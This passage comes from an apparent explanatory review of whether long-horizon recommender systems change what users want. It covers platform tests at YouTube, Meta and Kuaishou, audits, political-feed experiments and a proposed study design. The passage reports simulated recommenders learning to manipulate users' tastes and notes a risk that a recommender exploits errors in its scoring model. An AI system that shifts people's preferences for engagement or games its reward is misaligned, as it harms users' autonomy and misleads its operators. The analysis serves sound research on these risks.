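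If boredom is the better description, a recommender that plans ahead can gain by varying what it shows, provided that enjoyment recovers after a break. Drops in enjoyment measured over a minute or three days do not show whether or how quickly it recovers. They are also a poor guide to how enjoyment changes when someone watches different videos on one subject for a month.

A longer experiment with music suggests that tastes tend to return to where they were. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study by Liang and Willemsen, who followed four random groups of Spotify users for six weeks. Nudges such as a different default playlist led people to explore more at first. The extra exploration gradually faded, though it left some effect on their listening profiles.

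### Rewards, displayed ratings and convenient tastes

Curmei and colleagues base their rule that people move towards items that exceed their expectations on research into rewards and punishments. In the study closest to a recommender, the experimenters varied price, delivery cost and delivery time to make two simulated online shops more or less attractive. A significant share of shoppers chose the shop with the better terms. This shows that rewards change behaviour, but people can respond to cheap delivery without coming to want different goods. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that extending the finding from behaviour to preferences is their own assumption.

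Displayed ratings can influence what people say they like, an example of what psychologists call anchoring. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites 2013 work on how the ratings shown with recommended items affect people's preferences when they consume those items. Adomavicius and colleagues published on this effect that year. A viewer who would have given a film three stars might give it three and a half after seeing a prediction of four. That would distort the data the recommender learns from, and could make its predictions look more accurate than they are. But a higher rating for one film need not make the viewer want more films like it, and none of the main simulations includes displayed ratings.

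Carroll and colleagues assume that people adopt tastes the feed can satisfy, and this assumption has the least direct support. It comes from an economic theory that, as Curmei and colleagues note, can explain behaviour such as sour grapes, when people decide they dislike what they cannot have. The theory could explain such cases and still be wrong about why someone watches more cookery videos. An experimenter could test it on a feed by changing what people expect to see next month while keeping what they see now the same, and then measuring what they choose when everything is available.

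The Fox News experiment is weak evidence on this question. Under Carroll and colleagues' formula, a user whom the recommender has moved to 270°, and who then expects an even mix of content, values staying there at 0.86 and returning to 80° at −0.35. Such users would mostly keep their new taste when the recommender stopped pushing it. Most of the Fox viewers, by contrast, went back to their old channel. But they had been paid to watch CNN for a fixed period, so they had little reason to adapt their tastes to programming they expected to watch only temporarily.

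### Whether small effects could add up

The fading of an effect after a month does not by itself prevent it from building up on a platform that people use every day. Suppose each day's recommendations increase interest in a topic by g, and a fraction r of any increase survives until the next day. After many days the total increase approaches

g + rg + r²g + … = g/(1 − r)

If half of each day's increase disappears overnight, daily exposure never builds the total to more than twice the effect of one day. If each increase takes a week to halve, daily exposure could build the total to almost 11 times the effect of one day. A survey four weeks after a single day's exposure would probably still miss the effect, because only about 6% of it would remain.

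The disappearance of effects after the chatbot conversations is therefore weak evidence about how daily conversations would change people's feelings towards the parties. This limitation does not justify the polarisation rule, because the conversations had no measurable effect on participants' own positions that could accumulate with repetition. Bail and colleagues gave people opposing messages every day for a month, and the average shift among Republicans was still only 0.12 points. They measured opinions only before and after the treatment, so we cannot tell whether the shift was still growing when the month ended or had levelled off in the first week.

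## What studies of working recommenders show

Platforms, unlike laboratories, can run experiments on millions of people for months. Several companies have trained recommenders to plan ahead and published the effect on engagement. Their results suggest that the incentive found in the simulations also exists on real platforms, but they do not show what happened to users' tastes. The evidence on tastes comes from experiments and audits that researchers mostly designed to answer other questions.

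### Recommenders that plan ahead

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube. For three weeks, a small share of users got recommendations from a system designed to maximise engagement over several days of visits. A control group got the existing system, which ranked videos by the immediate engagement expected from each. Both systems used the same type of neural network and the same information about users, so they differed mainly in whether they accounted for later engagement. Throughout the test, users of the new system had more engagement time per session than the control group.

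*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another YouTube system from 2019, which used reinforcement learning to pick candidates from a catalogue of about a million videos. Its designers judged it by watch time. Other parts of YouTube's software still decided what appeared on the page.

YouTube has since used RL for ranking itself. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch a video, and later on its home page and in its short-video feed. The main reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch. The system learns from sequences of visits over the past few days, and scores each video by

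p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

The two probabilities are the chances that a user who reaches the video in the list will click on it or abandon the page. The lift is the predicted reward from now on if the user clicks, minus the predicted reward if they abandon the page. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 5% chance of abandonment and a lift of 3. It scores 2.0. Another has a 5% chance of a click, a 5% chance of abandonment and a lift of 5, so it scores 2.5 and ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to click on it. The first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the fraction in the formula raised it by another 0.66%.

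*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's test of a longer horizon in a recommender that allocates slots by auction, as advertising systems do. The recommender received one point for each "conversion", such as a purchase or a subscription, counted over about two weeks, which corresponds to a discount factor of roughly 0.8 per day. Meta compared two groups of 40 million users for six weeks. Conversions rose by 4% to 10%, although the long-term estimate made up less than 8% of the score that decided what people saw.

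Xu and colleagues say that a good policy gains partly by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". This closely resembles the incentive in the simulations, but a user's state here includes recent activity as well as interests. Someone who has just read three reviews of a camera is more likely to buy one, but may have wanted a camera all along.

The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou rewarded its recommender for bringing people back sooner. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) used a discount factor of 0.95 per session, so the gap before a visit 14 sessions ahead counted about half as much as the gap before the next one. They report that 0.95 worked better than the other values they tried. After 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often than those whose recommender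 used a conventional tuning method. Kuaishou then fully launched the system.

| Platform | Reward | How far ahead | Result of the live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 | Engagement | Several days | More engagement per session over three weeks |
| Meta, 2023 | Conversions | About two weeks | 4% to 10% more conversions over six weeks |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | Shorter gaps between visits | Discount factor of 0.95 per session | App opened 0.45% more often after 100 days |
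| YouTube, 2024 | Satisfaction with videos watched | Learns from the past few days | 0.21% more long-term satisfaction at first launch |

### Current practice

RL has become more common in recommenders, but often without a long horizon. OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system, is one of the generative recommenders that Yang and colleagues tested with simulated shoppers. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), its RL training generates 512 videos for each sampled user and uses a separate model to predict how much the user would like each one. Training then makes the recommender more likely to generate the high-scoring videos. The reward does not depend on what the user does on later visits, so this part of the training is myopic. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different risk, that the recommender may learn to exploit errors in the scoring model. This would raise its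 score without changing any user.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, likewise say that systems such as OneRec and OxygenREC learn to agree with an existing ranker and do not optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommender plans ahead within a listening session, but they evaluated it on past records and a model of users' responses. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent and two universities, reward a recommender for reproducing the next item that a person chose. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, trained for long-term satisfaction but tested only on simulated users, because live tests are expensive.

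Other companies pursue long-term goals with simpler methods. Pinterest, where people save images and ideas, trains models to predict which recommendations will lead to valuable behaviour later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system that favours items people are likely to save and come back to. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes another that also rewards recommendations that lead people to use Pinterest for purposes beyond their established interests. Pinterest has deployed the second system in several parts of its service.

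*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio app that used a related approach. One model predicted whether someone would try an item, and another predicted how strong a listening habit they would form with it. The approach rests on the hypothesis that recommendations make people more satisfied in the long run by helping them form such habits. A person may be very glad that the app suggested a podcast they now listen to every week. Still, these companies reward their recommenders for changes in what people do, and the simulated recommenders learned manipulation even without that reward.

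Kuaishou has also optimized recommendations for the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator, rather than just the viewer's next few visits. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on a fifth of short-video users in November and December 2024. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

### What these recommenders could learn to exploit

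With a long horizon, a recommender can gain clicks by changing users' tastes, but the training method may make that strategy hard to find. Meta's system estimates the value of showing an item once and then letting the old recommender take over. In the original two-topic example, the user clicks on topic A 50% of the time and on topic B 20% of the time. If the new system shows B once, the chance of a click on B rises to 30%, but the old recommender then returns to A. Showing B therefore loses 0.3 clicks on average with no later gain, so Meta's method would keep showing this user A.

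Repeating the procedure could change that. If each improved recommender becomes the starting point for the next, the system can first learn to show B to users who are one showing away from preferring it, then to users who are two showings away, and so on. It would need data on users at each stage. YouTube's 2019 system trained repeatedly on data its earlier versions had collected.

Kuaishou's 2023 system has a different limitation. It sets eight weights that determine how much predicted watch time, likes, follows and other responses count in the ranking, rather than choosing between topics such as football and cooking. It could help people form attachments to creators by increasing the weight on follows, but it could not easily steer a cooking fan into becoming a football fan.

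YouTube's current system can value videos individually, and the lift gives a video credit for what people watch after it. If a chess video gives many viewers a lasting interest in chess, the system could learn to rank it higher. But people who click on chess videos may have been about to spend an evening on YouTube anyway. Although the system adjusts for what it knows about each user, some of the lift may still reflect who clicked rather than the video's effect on them.

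None of the published gains settles whether recommenders change people's tastes, because a recommender can gain from planning ahead without changing them. It might avoid clickbait, or stop overusing a format that annoys people. *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) describes a five-day test on the Kwai app that included a rule putting a live stream into every batch of recommendations. Under this rule, people watched more live streams but used the app less and were less likely to return. An RL system that showed live streams more selectively avoided that loss.

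A real recommender can learn to make its users easier to please only if four things are true. Its choices must change what people see (exposure). What people see must change what they want (taste). Their new tastes must lead to more engagement later (payoff). Training must then shift the recommender toward the choices that produce this effect (learning). Most studies of real platforms test only exposure, or exposure and taste.

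### Audits of what recommenders show

There is strong evidence that recommenders respond to what people watch. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) used automated accounts that watched videos promoting misinformation and then videos debunking it. In some cases, YouTube's recommendations had narrowed detectably after 20 videos.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compares what people watched with what they would have watched if they had simply followed recommendations. The researchers built bots from the viewing histories of about 88,000 real users. The bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would learn that user's preferences. One bot then continued with the user's actual history, while others followed rules such as always picking a recommended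 video. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting its old preference within about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly.

Other audits have produced conflicting results about where YouTube leads people. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* cites one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users. It also cites Ledwich and Zaitsev, who studied 800 political channels and found that the recommender favoured mainstream and politically neutral material. The platform has changed over the years, and the audits used different methods. Curmei and colleagues conclude from several earlier audits that real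 systems do not show the strong polarisation that theoretical models predict.

Bots have no tastes to change, so these audits measure only exposure. A recommender that moderates political exposure could still shift users' tastes towards something profitable and unrelated to politics. And if its recommendations stop reflecting a partisan history within 30 videos, it may simply be adapting quickly, as a myopic recommender would.

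Companies can also deliberately change what their recommenders show people. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that YouTube corrected some of its predictions for a bias towards familiar material. During the test, people spent a larger share of their watch time on material that was new to them, while total watch time stayed about the same or rose slightly.

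### Experiments on political feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran experiments on consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The three-month study included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes, including polarisation on issues and hostility towards the other party, did not change significantly.

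In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but cut how much 23,377 users saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third over three months. This had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude, including ideological extremity.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested stronger changes over much less time. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, including sequences that became more extreme. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. The researchers stress that they tested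 only short exposure and that small effects would have been hard to detect.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users over ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among people who saw less of these posts, and about two points colder among those who saw more.

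The result shows that the order of posts in a feed can change how people feel within days, but not whether the change lasts or earns the platform anything. The researchers also chose in advance which posts to promote, so no recommender had to learn that such posts affect people.

A longer experiment on X suggests why removing an algorithm may have little effect even if introducing it has a considerable one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and took more conservative positions on some current issues, but those who moved the other way did not change comparably. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they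 kept following those accounts after it was switched off, so the activists' posts continued to appear in their feeds.

In the Meta experiments, too, people had used an algorithmic feed for years before some of them lost it. Removing it for three months tests whether any earlier influence wears off quickly. It is weaker evidence of how the algorithm would affect someone who had never used it.

### Learning to notice advertisements

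Google's research on search advertisements is the best evidence that users can be worth more to a platform after they change. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people learn to notice or ignore advertisements. Their experiments ran for months on large samples of Google's search traffic.

Hohnhold and colleagues had to separate changes in users from the direct effect of the advertisements users saw. If one group sees good advertisements for three months and another sees poor ones, the first group will click more during those months simply because its advertisements are better. The researchers therefore showed both groups the same advertisements afterwards, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. To follow the learning as it happened, they also compared people who had been in an experiment for a long time with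 people who entered it for only a day.

People who had seen relevant advertisements that led to good pages became more likely to click on later ones, while people who had seen poor ones became less likely to click. The study therefore provides evidence for exposure and payoff together, and for a lasting change in users' behaviour. It is less clear whether users' tastes changed, because someone who has learned that Google's advertisements are often useful may still want the same products as before.

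In response, Google built a model to predict the long-term response from short-term measurements, gave advertisement quality more weight in its auction and halved the number of search advertisements on mobile phones. Hohnhold and colleagues estimated that people's improved response would more than make up for the lost revenue. Engineers, rather than a learning algorithm, discovered and exploited the effect, but they had the same incentive that a long-horizon recommender would have. That incentive led to fewer and better advertisements, because people stopped clicking when they were shown too many advertisements or poor ones.

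The table shows what each of the main studies tested.

| Study | Sample and duration | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual bots on YouTube | Histories of about 88,000 users | Exposure | Recommendations were less partisan than users' own choices |
| Chronological feeds on Meta's platforms | 23,391 and 21,373 users, three months | Exposure and political attitudes | Exposure changed, attitudes did not |
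| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 users, three months | Exposure and political attitudes | Exposure changed, attitudes did not |
| Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube | Nearly 9,000 people, short exposure | Exposure and policy views | Viewing changed, views changed little |
| Reordered feeds on X | 1,256 users, ten days | Exposure and feelings towards parties | Feelings moved by about two points in 100 |
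| Algorithmic feed on X | Almost 5,000 users, seven weeks | Exposure, opinions and follows | Introducing it changed some opinions, removing it did not |
| Google search advertisements | Large samples of traffic, months | Exposure, lasting response and payoff | Good advertisements made later clicks more likely |

### Why short experiments can miss slow changes

The null results on political attitudes rule out large, quick effects of the changes that researchers made, but they are much weaker evidence against slow ones. An experiment with 10,000 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. If one feed shifted people's tastes by 0.0002 standard deviations a day relative to the other, and the shifts added up without fading, the groups would differ by 0.018 standard deviations after 90 days. The experiment would miss a difference of that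 size about three times in four. After five years the groups would differ by 0.37 standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group ahead of 64% of the other.

Nobody has shown that a feed produces lasting shifts of this kind. The calculation shows only that a large effect over five years is compatible with the results of a careful three-month experiment. A recommender could detect a smaller effect than the researchers could, because it learns from billions of interactions. But it would still have to connect a recommendation with engagement months later, and the published systems look ahead by days or weeks.

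These experiments also measured different outcomes from the simulations. Most measured political attitudes, but a recommender can benefit from any change in what people want to watch. Someone might develop a taste for long true-crime videos without becoming more or less polarised, and the surveys in the 2020 experiments would not have detected that change in taste.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects that work through other people. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts by friends who use the algorithmic one, and by creators who have learned what it promotes. If the algorithm has changed what everyone posts, both groups see the changed posts, so comparing the groups doesn't measure that effect.

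### Why a change in users does not show what a recommender learned

When an experiment does find a change, the recommender may not have learned to cause it. X's algorithm promoted conservative material, possibly because people who already agreed with that material engaged with it. The changes in other people's opinions could then be a side effect, like the drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service when the recommender chose topics at random.

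Kuaishou's 100-day test shows how hard it is to tell from engagement alone whether the recommender kept learning or the users changed. The gain in how often people opened the app grew steadily until day 80, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training, but people might also have been forming a habit, which would produce a similar curve even if the recommender had stopped learning on the first day. If both happened, the recommender might have been learning to encourage the habit. A test like Google's, with both groups using the same recommender from day 100 onwards, would help because any remaining difference would come from the users.

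### An experiment that would test transfer

The most informative experiment would randomly assign users to a myopic recommender or one with a long horizon, then measure their tastes outside the feed. Both recommenders would need the same network, data and catalogue, as in YouTube's 2019 test. The experiment should last many months and include three kinds of measurement.

1. **Choices from a common slate.** At the start and every few months, everyone chooses from the same set of items, which no recommender has personalised. Each item comes with a short preview, so that people who have merely heard of more things do not appear to have different tastes. People then watch what they chose, which gives them a reason to choose honestly.
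2. **Engagement under a common recommender.** At the end, both groups use the same recommender for a few weeks. If people from the long-horizon group engage more, they have become more valuable to the platform.
3. **A comparison with a recommender that has no reason to change tastes.** A third group uses an influence-blind version of the long-horizon recommender, trained on the same principle as Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific recommenders.

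If choices from the common slate were the same in every group, the long-horizon recommender's extra engagement would have come from something other than a change in users' tastes. If its users' choices had shifted but they engaged no more than the others under the common recommender, their tastes would have changed without benefiting the platform. A shift that was much larger than the third group's and also raised engagement would be strong evidence that a real recommender had learned what the simulated ones learned.

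The third group would be the hardest to arrange because the company would need a trustworthy model of how tastes change. Even without that group, the experiment would show whether planning ahead changes tastes more than myopic recommendation does. No company appears to have published such an experiment, but several studies contain parts of it.

YouTube's 2019 test compared the right two recommenders but measured only engagement, and only for three weeks. Google's experiments put both groups under the same conditions at the end, but they were about advertisements. *RecoMind* (2025) is a narrower test of whether results from simulation carry over to people. Its recommender learned by RL in a simulated environment and then increased engagement within sessions on a real video platform, so some of what a recommender learns from simulated users works on people. The designers kept the new recommender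 close to the existing one for safety, and the results do not cover changes in taste.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify that gave about 900,000 users either podcast recommendations based on their music listening or a list of podcasts popular with people like them. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29% and made each person's choice of podcasts 12% less varied. They also affected what people played from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. A common slate would provide the same kind of evidence, but people may have been returning to shows they had just discovered. Both sets of recommendations aimed to increase podcast listening, so the experiment did not compare a short horizon with a long one.

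Academics can run their own recommender with real users on a small scale. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a research platform for video recommendation that 30 students each used for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. One group was recommended videos similar to the one they were watching, and the other was recommended a mix from five categories. Researchers could add a common slate to such a platform quite easily, but they could not recruit enough people for long enough to detect a slow change.

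Large platforms have enough users to detect small differences in taste. An experiment with 40,000 users in each group answering a survey or choosing from the same list of items would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Meta's six-week test had a thousand times as many users in each group.
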